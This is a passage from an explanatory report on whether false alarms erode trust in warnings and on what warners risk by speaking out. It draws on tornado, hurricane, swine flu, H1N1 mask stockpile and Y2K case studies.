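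The ratio also doesn't cover everything people remember. Lim and colleagues calculated it from July 2011 onwards, so it excludes the tornadoes that killed 252 people in Alabama that April. Residents of the state may have taken warnings seriously in 2016 because of that outbreak, whatever happened in the following five years.

A false hurricane alarm is harder on people than a false tornado alarm, because leaving home for several days is much more disruptive than going to a basement. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* reviews several studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect later decisions to take protective action, including Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of repeated evacuation orders. Part of the reason may be that a hurricane that spares one stretch of coast often hits another, so residents can see on television that the order was a response to a real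 storm, even if they did not need to leave.

In a 2016 study by Lindell and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, people who had experienced false alarms were somewhat less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Several results like this do not rule out a modest effect, but they make it unlikely that people generally ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

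Officials often assume that false alarms make people more likely to ignore later warnings. Before Hurricane Sandy reached the north-eastern United States in October 2012, the Weather Service urged people who thought the storm was "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* describes this as a response to concern about public scepticism. A resident in the storm's path had told reporters that people might ignore the warning because of earlier false alarms. Such remarks show that people expect a cry-wolf effect in others, but they don't show that it happens.

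### When people tire of warnings

Australian bushfires are a good setting for separating warning fatigue from the cry-wolf effect. During a hot, dry summer, people may hear about dangerous conditions for weeks before any fire comes near them. Mackie's *Warning fatigue* (2014) deals with this setting.

Mackie's later briefing note distinguishes a single false alarm from a series. If people understand why a false alarm happened, they will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms. Mackie therefore recommends that agencies include the uncertainty in every warning and explain afterwards why a predicted event did not happen. (The note uses "near miss" in another sense, for a dangerous event that came without a warning but did no harm.)

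Explaining a false alarm may restore trust in a warning system, but the explanation is one more message for people who may already be tired of messages. Sending warnings only to the people at risk would reduce fatigue more.

Lim and colleagues' surveys come closest to testing warning fatigue and the cry-wolf effect separately, because they included both the number of tornado warnings and the false-alarm ratio in each county. Neither predicted protective action, which is evidence against both effects, at least where people hear two or three tornado warnings a year. It is weak evidence about hospital wards where alarms sound all day. Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms in intensive care units can make nurses less responsive, which endangers patients. Those alarms are both frequent and false, so either effect could be responsible.

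When warnings about different hazards share a channel, fatigue from one kind of alert can also make people miss another, even if the second kind has had no false alarms. US authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts to mobile phones in the system's first ten years, for dangers ranging from severe weather to missing children. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, points out that someone who receives too many missing-person alerts may turn alerts off and then miss one for a deadly tornado.

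Embarrassment may also lead people to ignore warnings. Mackie, drawing on Breznitz, observes that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. Lim and colleagues asked how people felt during a tornado warning and after it proved false. On a five-point scale, embarrassment rose by only 0.12, while relief rose by 1.63 and gratitude by 1.38. Anger did not change significantly. Most people seem glad that the tornado did not come, which may help explain why they put up with so many false alarms.

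People's predictions about their own behaviour were less clear. In the same surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess future warnings. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. The official advice for most people is to shelter immediately, so a false alarm may do harm by delaying people who still intend to respond.

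### How much applies to a rare global danger

Warnings about a pandemic, a nuclear war or an uncontrollable AI system differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and residents may hear several more from the same agency that year. Warnings of global dangers are rarer, and it may take decades to learn whether they were right.

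On 13 January 2018, a false emergency alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. DeYoung and colleagues later surveyed people who had received the alert and found that their reactions differed. Nautilus reports that at least one said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more prepared to take precautions next time.

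The other case is Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington state, downstream from a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the dam's warning siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents tried to flee, and some believed they were about to die. By spring 2024 there had been eight false alarms. After each one, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One woman who had tried to escape the first time said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior centre said the experience had left the centre better prepared.

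Carnation appears to have a real cry-wolf effect, even for a danger that could destroy the town. But the false alarms came from faulty equipment and workers' mistakes, so residents had good reason to think the siren was unreliable. If engineers had warned of a 5% chance of a dam failure and the dam had held, residents would have learned much less about whether to trust the next warning. JungKyu Rhys Lim, the lead researcher on the southeastern surveys, told Nautilus that the way people respond to familiar tornado alarms may not predict how people would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. Southeastern residents' tolerance for false tornado warnings also may not extend to warnings of a global disaster.

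That tolerance probably depends on how little each false alarm requires of people. Going to a basement takes a few minutes, whereas preparing for a pandemic or restricting a technology can cost billions of dollars. A false alarm may also be harder to forget when it comes from a well-known person who has asked for a large sacrifice. Residents in the tornado studies could not say how often their local forecasters had been wrong, but journalists and opponents can easily keep a list of a famous scientist's failed predictions.

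Other findings are more likely to apply to other dangers, because they do not depend on how large or frequent the danger is. Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both found that people know little about a warner's record. A warner with a good record therefore cannot assume that the public knows about it, and one with a poor record may have lost less trust than critics suppose. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviewed how people respond to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident, which is also a rare event. It found significant evidence that protective action depends on what the warning contains and how it reaches people, both of which warners can change even after a false alarm.

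People may also ignore a global danger for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, Breznitz (1986) described the frustration of trying to comprehend nuclear war while hearing how little people engaged with it. If people avoid the subject because it is too frightening, a more accurate warning may not get their attention.

The largest gap in this research concerns the people who decide whether to fund protection. In the tornado and hurricane studies, residents made quick decisions about their own safety. A government or foundation can take months, hire experts to check the warning, and compare it with other uses of the money. This might make it less prone to the reflex that Breznitz observed in the laboratory. But its officials may have to defend the money they spent on the last false alarm, and most of them will not personally suffer if they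 fail to prevent a disaster.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles a funding decision, because participants had to pay for protection before they knew whether they would need it. False alarms reduced how much they spent. But participants were spending their own points to prevent their own losses, and they learned each result before making the next decision. A health ministry deciding whether to renew a vaccine stockpile may have only one earlier scare to learn from, and its officials may disagree about whether that scare was a false alarm.

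## What a wrong warning costs the person who gave it

False alarms may also discourage people from giving warnings. An expert who expects blame for a false alarm may say nothing, even if the audience would have listened.

In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected that if the danger did not occur, others would call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. There is fairly good evidence that people fear this blame, but less evidence about how much they would actually receive. The studies did not measure whether people who give wrong warnings lose funding.

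### Why a justified warning usually looks wrong

In the first study, 397 people in the United States imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. By the cost–loss rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the harm it would prevent exceeds $200 billion, which is $100,000 per death if the virus would kill two million people. But there was a 95% chance that the virus would not appear and the money would seem wasted.

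*The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* (Caviola, 2024) reports an experiment in which half the participants learned that their warning would be public and half that it would be anonymous. Willingness to warn averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so participants had no reason to think an anonymous warning would be less useful. Fear of blame made people more hesitant but did not silence most of them. Even in the public group, average willingness to warn was above the middle of the scale.

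A simple model shows why an expert might hesitate to give a warning. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) considers an expert deciding whether to endorse a risky project. Let p be the chance of success, G the expert's gain from a visible success and D the loss of reputation from a visible failure. Endorsing the project benefits the expert when pG is greater than (1 − p)D. The same calculation applies to a warning if p is the chance of the disaster, G the gain from being right and D the loss from being wrong. The expert then benefits from warning only if G is more than 19 times D when the chance of disaster is 5%, or more than 99 times D when it is 1%.

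The gain from being right may be small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A physicist who objected in public would be a laughingstock if nothing happened, and would have little time to benefit from being right if the disaster came. Either way, colleagues might blame the physicist for ruining the best opportunity in a generation to advance fundamental physics. The article presents this as a plausible reason for silence, but it is not evidence that any physicist was hiding a real concern.

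The model in *Reputational Conservatism* also assumes that as experts become more respected, they lose more from failure relative to what they gain from success. The most respected experts therefore need the highest chance of success before they endorse anything risky. If this holds for warnings, the people whose warnings would have the most influence are the slowest to give them. However, the same caution would make respected scientists slower to endorse a dangerous experiment, so concern for reputation does not always work against safety.

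### Which warnings people most fear giving

Three further studies compared an unlikely, severe risk with a likely, smaller one. In one study, some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. Both groups would warn under their own names unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

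Elected local policymakers imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences considered two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. The table gives average ratings. For the policymakers, a higher figure means a stronger preference for signing the article.

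| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 people in the US | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same 539 people | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 US local policymakers | Signing rather than anonymity (1–5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The differences are all in the same direction, but they are modest. The policymakers leaned towards signing even when the risk was unlikely. In a Chinese version of the storm study, the 381 participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever risk they were warning about.

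Participants in the storm and revenue studies were going to warn in any case, so their answers show that they wanted anonymity, not that they tended to keep quiet. The risks differed in severity as well as likelihood. A prediction of 100 million deaths may sound alarmist at any probability, so the low probability may not explain the whole difference.

### How much blame people actually give

The fear has some basis, because people judging a warning show outcome bias. Caviola illustrates it with a bet on one roll of a die, which pays $10 for a four and costs $1 for any other number. The player gains 83 cents on average but loses five times out of six. A player who loses and concludes that the bet was a mistake is showing outcome bias. Participants in the study of blame considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the risk did not occur than if it did. Judges and lawyers made the same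 error, although their work requires them to assess other people's decisions fairly.

Outcome bias can also protect people who keep quiet. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the harms of forecasting, gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely after putting others at risk. An expert who says nothing about a 5% risk will usually be lucky too, and few people will ever know that the expert could have warned them.

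A low rating for one decision is much less serious than a ruined reputation. Cao, van Prooijen and van Vugt (2026), in *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power*, asked 1,437 participants in four experiments to rate leaders who had misjudged a threat. In one experiment, a company's computers failed just before an important commercial event. Department leaders either blamed a cyber-attack by another company when the cause was a bug, or blamed a bug when the cause was an attack.

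When the two companies were competitors, participants rated leaders who made a false accusation about as competent as leaders who missed an attack (3.9 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale). When the companies were partners, participants rated the leaders who made a false accusation as less competent (3.6 versus 4.1). Those who made false accusations consistently seemed less warm, but during conflict they also seemed more dominant, which some followers want in a leader.

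These leaders accused a rival of causing something that had already happened, so the results may not apply to someone who forecasts a pandemic. The comparison also makes the false alarm look better, because the alternative was a leader who had missed a real attack. A scientist deciding whether to warn is more likely to worry that, if nothing happens, they will look worse than colleagues who kept quiet.

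The first of the four experiments comes closer to that comparison. Participants imagined belonging to a tribe in which people had died of snake bites. The leader either accused a rival tribe of sending the snakes or said they had arrived by accident. Leaders who turned out to be wrong averaged 4.0 for competence, and those who turned out to be right averaged 5.7. Leaders who were wrong were rated lower whichever explanation they had given.

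Cao and colleagues also give followers a reason to be lenient. If followers punish every false alarm, leaders will become less willing to raise suspicions and will miss more real threats. That argument supports tolerating honest mistakes, but if followers forgave every false alarm, leaders would have no reason to check their suspicions first.

### What imagined warnings leave out

Most of the evidence on reluctance to warn comes from people imagining what they would do. The researchers told participants how likely the danger was, whereas real experts must decide how far to trust their own estimates and may keep quiet because they doubt them. Participants also had no employer to offend or grant to lose, so the studies may understate the reluctance. But an expert who has spent years studying a deadly virus may feel a stronger duty to speak than someone who has read a paragraph about one. The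 policymakers and AI researchers considered risks closer to their own work, but they too were only imagining giving a warning.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants wanted to appear well informed to evaluators, who compared each participant's report with what happened. Participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This is consistent with a theory in which people hide information that points to an outcome everyone considers improbable, as early evidence of an unlikely disaster would.

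Fear of blame also appears among people who have kept quiet. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* includes answers from 232 nurses who had not reported all their exposures. About 45% gave strong weight to the fear that others would blame them or think them careless. But when they had to choose the single most important reason, only 12.5% chose fear of blame, slightly fewer than the 13.8% who chose a long or complicated reporting process. The nurses had not reported accidents that had already happened, which is different from withholding a forecast, but their answers suggest that removing the fear of blame would not be enough if reporting remained difficult.

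None of this shows how a false alarm affects funding. A foundation might think less of a scientist whose warning was wrong but keep paying because the danger still matters. It might also end the grant without blaming anyone, because another project needs the money. The experiments also do not show whether seeing one warner blamed makes the next one keep quiet. This spillover could happen even if the public's trust had not changed.

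### Ways to limit the blame

Stating the probability is the remedy with the most direct support. In one of Caviola and colleagues' studies, participants judged a person whose warning had not come true to be more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said how likely the risk was. Stating the probability may also help the audience respond. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and comply with winter weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

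But hedged language may not move politicians, who hear confident demands for urgent action every day. Admitting uncertainty can also make an expert seem ignorant, and *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* predicts that the media will drop the numbers anyway. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich et al., 2025) examines negative expressions of probability, such as "unlikely". Saying "there is a 5% chance" avoids the negative wording.

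Warners can also be uncertain about the danger but firm about the response, for example by saying that the virus has a 5% chance of appearing and that the government should pay for a vaccine now. This is close to what worked in the study, where the warner called the risk unlikely but worth addressing. However, the study measured the warner's reputation, not whether officials would act, so we don't know how much political support a warner loses by stating a low probability. A confident warning may win more support now, but it damages the warner's credibility far more if it proves wrong.

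Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn. Caviola's example is an asteroid that anyone can see in the sky. If it misses, critics can't easily claim that the person who gave the warning imagined the danger. But clear evidence of a new virus, for example, may come too late to develop a vaccine. Experts who always waited for such evidence would never warn about speculative risks, which *Crying wolf* found people especially reluctant to mention. They could instead publish their reasoning with the warning, so that later critics can see what they knew at the time.

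People were also much more willing to warn about an unlikely but large risk if others had already done so. They would then share the blame if the warning proved wrong. Caviola and colleagues simulated how this could start a chain of warnings. In the simulation, the experts who consider the danger most likely, or who care least about their reputations, speak first and make it easier for the rest to follow.

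The same process can spread a bad warning. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007) describes how a belief becomes more plausible as more people express it. People adopt the belief partly because others seem to hold it and partly to protect their own reputations. A hundred signatures on a warning may therefore represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. The first people to speak are also likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, so early warnings may exaggerate how alarmed the field as a whole is.

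Institutions could reduce both problems by collecting experts' estimates separately and publishing them together. Caviola similarly proposes that institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely and speculative ones. Experts would then be answering a question instead of raising an alarm, and nobody would have to go first. The idea is sensible, but the studies did not test it.

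The virus study provides experimental support for anonymous channels. Of the nurses who had under-reported, 59% wanted an anonymous or confidential option, and a similar share wanted an explicit no-blame policy. But real decision-makers may not take anonymous warnings as seriously as the experimenters promised. Anonymity also hides the warner's record, which the audience needs in order to tell a careful forecaster from a careless one.

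Caviola suggests publishing the warner's estimate, arguments, evidence and expertise, but not their name. If the warner used the same pseudonym each time, the audience could also track how accurate their warnings were. In a small field, though, colleagues might recognise the warner from the arguments alone.

Experts can also protect their credibility by telling people in advance that their advice may change. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, studied reactions to changing COVID-19 advice among 300 people in Canada and the United States. Describing the advice as inconsistent made scientists and health authorities seem less expert, but telling people beforehand that it might change offset this effect. An expert warning of a 5% risk could likewise say at the start that the disaster will probably not happen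 and that preparing for it is still worth the money. The study tested revised advice rather than a disaster that never came, so it is unclear whether this would protect the expert after a false alarm.

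## Government preparedness after Y2K and two influenza scares

After an expensive precaution proves unnecessary, or seems to, governments must decide whether to keep paying for protection. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent heavily on repairing computers before the year 2000, and very little went wrong when it arrived. In 2009 many countries bought vaccine for an influenza pandemic that proved much milder than they had feared.

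If these experiences made governments neglect preparedness, protection should have fallen below its level before each warning. The clearest decline was in France, where the state's stock of protective masks almost disappeared after 2009, but criticism of the 2009 response was probably not the main reason. After the 1976 scare, Congress refused to make a federal influenza programme permanent, but no such programme had existed before the scare.

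### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In January 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which caused about 546,000 excess deaths in the United States according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013). David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population. He argued in a memorandum that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March, and Congress appropriated $135 million.

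The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned an official study of what followed. In that study, *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that Ford never received an estimate of how likely a pandemic was. In July, after months without a new case, he asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but officials had given no estimate that they could lower. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give a number.

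Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Only one more person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu without an obvious link to pigs. Doctors had also reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

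Early figures suggested that the vaccine made Guillain-Barré syndrome about 11 times more likely. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations.

The cost–loss rule can include this harm. At the early estimate, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths. *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes about 70,000 excess deaths to the influenza of 1957–58 and puts the effectiveness of 1970s influenza vaccines at about 60%. A vaccine that good might have prevented about 42,000 deaths in a similar pandemic. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above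 about 1 in 400. Nobody knew the vaccine's risk in March 1976, but the calculation shows that a low chance of a pandemic did not by itself make the campaign foolish.

A better objection is that the government could have made the vaccine and stockpiled it, as one member of CDC's advisory committee proposed. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only the decision to manufacture was urgent, and that officials could have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating. Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the campaign under him, reply in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of another outbreak. If they were right, stockpiling would have given most of the protection,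 and the false alarm would have cost money without paralysing anyone.

Sencer and Millar also describe the financial risk of an unnecessary campaign as minimal, since $137 million in 1976 was equivalent to less than $500 million in 2006. But *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977), by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the campaign's cost overruns diverted funds from venereal disease control and school immunisation. This crowding out would have happened even if the epidemic had arrived.

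### What the public and Congress did afterwards

The public was about as willing to get an influenza vaccine the following year as it had been before the scare. The table gives survey estimates from the Office of Technology Assessment's report.

| Season | People vaccinated (millions) | Share of people aged 65 and over | Share of people at high medical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 18.7 | 21.5% | 21.0% |
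| 1975–76 | 17.1 | 21.1% | 19.6% |
| 1976–77 | 43.2 | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| 1977–78 | 20.4 | 23.5% | 20.8% |

Vaccination fell by more than half after the campaign, mainly because a huge federal effort had ended. A comparison with the years before 1976 shows no sign of lasting distrust. The scare may still have done some harm that the campaign's publicity offset by introducing many people to influenza vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg thought its net effect on public opinion was small and possibly positive.

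Officials, doctors, journalists and members of Congress judged the campaign much more harshly, and overwhelmingly remembered it as a "fiasco", a "disaster" or a "tragedy". It most visibly damaged Sencer's career. Califano replaced him in February 1977, partly because the affair had made him less effective. Yet the next day Califano released the suspended vaccine for people at high risk, because some of the doses also covered a different influenza strain that had broken out in a Miami nursing home. He had let journalists attend the experts' discussion and followed the experts' advice, and the newspapers that had attacked the campaign praised the decision.

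A year later, Califano asked Congress for $15 million to start a permanent programme for people at high risk. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", which is direct evidence that the earlier failure damaged the next proposal. However, a House subcommittee held back because it was waiting for a report on who should pay when a vaccine injures someone, a dispute that had nearly stopped the 1976 campaign. President Jimmy Carter's budget examiners also wanted a smaller programme than Califano did.

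Congress never established the permanent programme, but Califano's department ran small ones in the next two winters. Iskander and colleagues report that it bought 3.4 million doses for 1978–79 and 2.4 million for 1979–80, after initially planning to buy 8 to 9 million. They attribute the cuts, and the end of the programme after 1980, to budget constraints. People received fewer than half of the doses, which would have been a reason to cut the programme even if everyone had trusted CDC.

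The 1976 scare and the return in 1977 of an influenza strain that had not circulated for two decades prompted federal agencies to produce their first national pandemic plan in 1978. They revised it in 1983, but in 1995 fewer than 60% of state health departments saw a need for their own plan. Large sums came only after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the return of H5N1 bird flu in 2003. States eventually received $550 million to prepare for a pandemic, and the federal government began buying enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population.

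The 25-year wait is weak evidence of damage from the 1976 false alarm, because the government had also neglected pandemic planning before then. The alarm seems to have made some members of Congress less willing, for a few years, to expand protection, but it did not stop the government from preparing once a new threat worried senior officials.

### The pandemic of 2009 and the charge of exaggeration

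In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus, which was also descended from pig viruses. American officials paid close attention to the lessons of 1976. Even so, *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found a mismatch among media reports, the government's messages and what the public believed about the vaccine.

Unlike in 1976, a pandemic did occur in 2009, so the warning was not strictly a false alarm. People disputed its severity instead. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives a worldwide toll of 18,500 deaths, compared with 1.5 to 2 million in 1957–58. The 18,500 figure included only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and later estimates ran to hundreds of thousands.

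Two Canadian doctors, quoted in Inside Story, blamed WHO's rigid adherence to its existing plans. They argued that WHO had dropped the requirement that a pandemic cause widespread and severe disease just before a virus appeared that met only the looser definition. Governments had written contracts and emergency plans that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so a declaration based only on how far a virus had spread could commit them to measures meant for a deadly one.

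In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and criticised the secrecy around advisers' links to drug companies. WHO had appointed an outside committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the co-author of the 1976 study, to review its response. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it accepted that WHO had described pandemics inconsistently and had been wrong to keep its emergency advisers' names secret. It also concluded that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

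These findings are compatible because WHO could have acted honestly and still communicated the severity badly, and governments could have bought too much vaccine while remaining unprepared for something worse.

### How France ran out of masks

France became the best-known example of over-ordering. It ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 65 million, assuming each person would need two. Fewer than a tenth of the population got the vaccine, and in January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses. When COVID-19 arrived ten years later, France was desperately short of masks, but that alone does not show that ridicule over the vaccines had put ministers off preparedness.

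The French Senate's inquiry into the COVID-19 response can help test that explanation. Its report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), traces France's mask stockpile to 2005, when H5N1 led WHO to ask governments to prepare for a pandemic. France set a target of a billion surgical masks, mainly for patients and the people around them, and a billion FFP2 masks, which filter the air and protect the wearer. The two stocks shrank at different times.

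| Date | FFP2 masks (millions) | Surgical masks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 700 | 796 to 1,600 (figures differ) |
| 2013 | 380 | not given |
| 2016 | 0.7 | 750 |
| End of 2017 | not given | 714 |
| Early 2020 | about 1 | 100 to 117 |

The French government bought 408 million FFP2 masks in July 2009, during the H1N1 pandemic. The state distributed 180 million of them, and all but 48 million came back. Hospitals had used few against H1N1. In April 2010 Didier Houssin, the director-general of health, asked an expert council whether the state should rebuild the stock. In July 2011 the council advised reserving FFP2 masks for the most exposed workers, but recommended that the state stock both FFP2 and surgical masks.

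In January 2012 Houssin's successor proposed that France buy no more FFP2 masks until 2014, citing the large remaining stock, the low use in 2009 and the council's narrower advice. Purchases never resumed, and the stock disappeared as the masks expired after about five years. The 2009 pandemic contributed to this decision by showing officials how few masks hospitals had used, which is different from a loss of trust in people who warn about pandemics.

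In May 2013 the government's defence and security secretariat issued new guidance that left each employer to decide whether to stock masks for its staff. Health officials took this to mean that hospitals would supply themselves and the state no longer needed FFP2 masks, although the guidance did not tell the state to give up its stock. But they had no reliable way to check what hospitals were storing. In February 2020 they found that hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

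The surgical masks lasted longer. François Bourdillon, who took over the stock in 2016, told the Assemblée nationale that he inherited 750 million. Official figures for 2009 disagree, so it is uncertain how stable the stock had been until then. A former health official gave Deroche and colleagues a figure of 796 million, while an earlier Sénat document lists 1.6 billion. If the higher figure is right, about half the surgical masks had also gone by 2016.

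The final collapse of France's mask stock had a more specific cause. A European standard introduced in 2014 limited how many bacteria a surgical mask could carry. France did not have its old masks tested until 2018, when inspectors rejected 613 million. The director-general of health ordered them destroyed and called for a firm purchase of only 50 million replacements, fewer than the number of usable masks due to expire the next year. The agency in charge of the stock did not place the order until July 2019.

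The small order was deliberate. In June 2018, before the test results arrived, health officials had written that a target of about a billion masks was no longer justified. They wanted a smaller stock, backed by agreements with manufacturers to increase production in an emergency. When they asked French producers what they could supply, only one replied. It could make 8.2 million masks a month after 12 weeks' notice, and France would get 15% of them. In 2020 the state had to order about four billion masks, some at up to 30 times the normal price.

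Two witnesses gave the inquiry broader explanations. Houssin, who had built up the stock, said France had more or less abandoned pandemic planning for political and financial reasons. The political reason was criticism that the government had done too much between 2005 and 2009. Xavier Bertrand, a former health minister, blamed short-term budgeting. Both had reasons to defend their records. Bertrand was health minister again from November 2010 to May 2012, according to the Assemblée nationale, so the chief of staff who approved the pause in buying was his own.

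Houssin's explanation is plausible for the general loss of interest in preparedness, and officials were unlikely to write in a memorandum that they feared more ridicule. But the documents from the time point to low use, expert advice, a shift of responsibility to employers and a wish for a cheaper system. The Sénat's summary of the inquiry attributes the shortage directly to the 2018 decision on surgical masks, and also to choices made earlier in the decade. The embarrassment in 2010 may have made those choices easier, but officials could have made them without it.

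### Whether the year-2000 repairs were necessary

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The fault, known as Y2K, was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. Experts disagreed about how much would fail at the end of 1999. The more alarming forecasts included power cuts, bank failures and the breakdown of food supplies.

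The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. When 2000 arrived, a few systems failed. The US military lost the ability to process some spy-satellite data for several days, and a computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. But electricity, banking and air travel continued almost normally worldwide.

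People who had worked on the repairs said that nothing happened because they had done their job, an argument known as the prevention paradox. Others concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Places that prepared less provide a test of these explanations. Italy, Russia and South Korea made much less effort than the United States or Britain but also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that small businesses and American schools, many of which were unprepared, also had little trouble. He concluded that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

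The comparison is not quite fair to those who made the repairs. Countries that started late could use corrected software that American companies had already paid to develop. Some also depended less on old computers, which were the most likely to contain the fault. Organisations that fixed a failure quietly in January had no reason to announce it.

These objections make it hard to say how much of the money was wasted, but they do not justify the most alarming forecasts. If a modest lack of preparation could have brought down a country's power grid or banks, it should have done so somewhere. The prevention paradox therefore probably applies to particular systems, such as a bank's accounts program in which engineers found and fixed a fault, but not to the predicted collapse of society.

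The same test shows that vaccination was not why the two influenza scares did less harm than feared. Swine flu did not spread in 1976 even in countries that vaccinated nobody against it. Too few people in France received the 2009 vaccine for it to explain why the pandemic was mild there.

There is little sign that Y2K reduced support for computer security. In January 2000, a week after the date passed, President Bill Clinton proposed about $2 billion for protecting critical computer systems and infrastructure in the next budget, roughly 15% more than the year before. His staff had prepared much of that plan before anyone knew how the new year would turn out, so the proposal is weak evidence that support survived Y2K. Federal spending on computer security rose after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but security budgets of every kind were growing then, which could have hidden any loss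 of trust.

### Who bore the cost

In 1976 the people who suffered most were a few hundred who had followed the government's advice to get vaccinated. When a precaution injures people, critics can point to the victims, but nobody can identify the people it might have saved. Researchers also later linked one brand of the 2009 vaccine, used in Europe, to rare cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. But the main complaint in France was about money, and the masks that France later let expire had hurt nobody. The harm a precaution causes is therefore a poor predictor of what governments will cut.

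How a government pays for protection may matter more. Computer owners paid for most of the Y2K work. They needed the repair only once and often got newer equipment as well. After the date passed, a disappointed legislature had no annual programme to cancel. A mask stockpile needs new money every few years, and France lost most of its FFP2 masks without anyone having to propose abolishing the stockpile. Califano's influenza programme was similarly vulnerable because he had to return to Congress for money while its members still remembered 1976.

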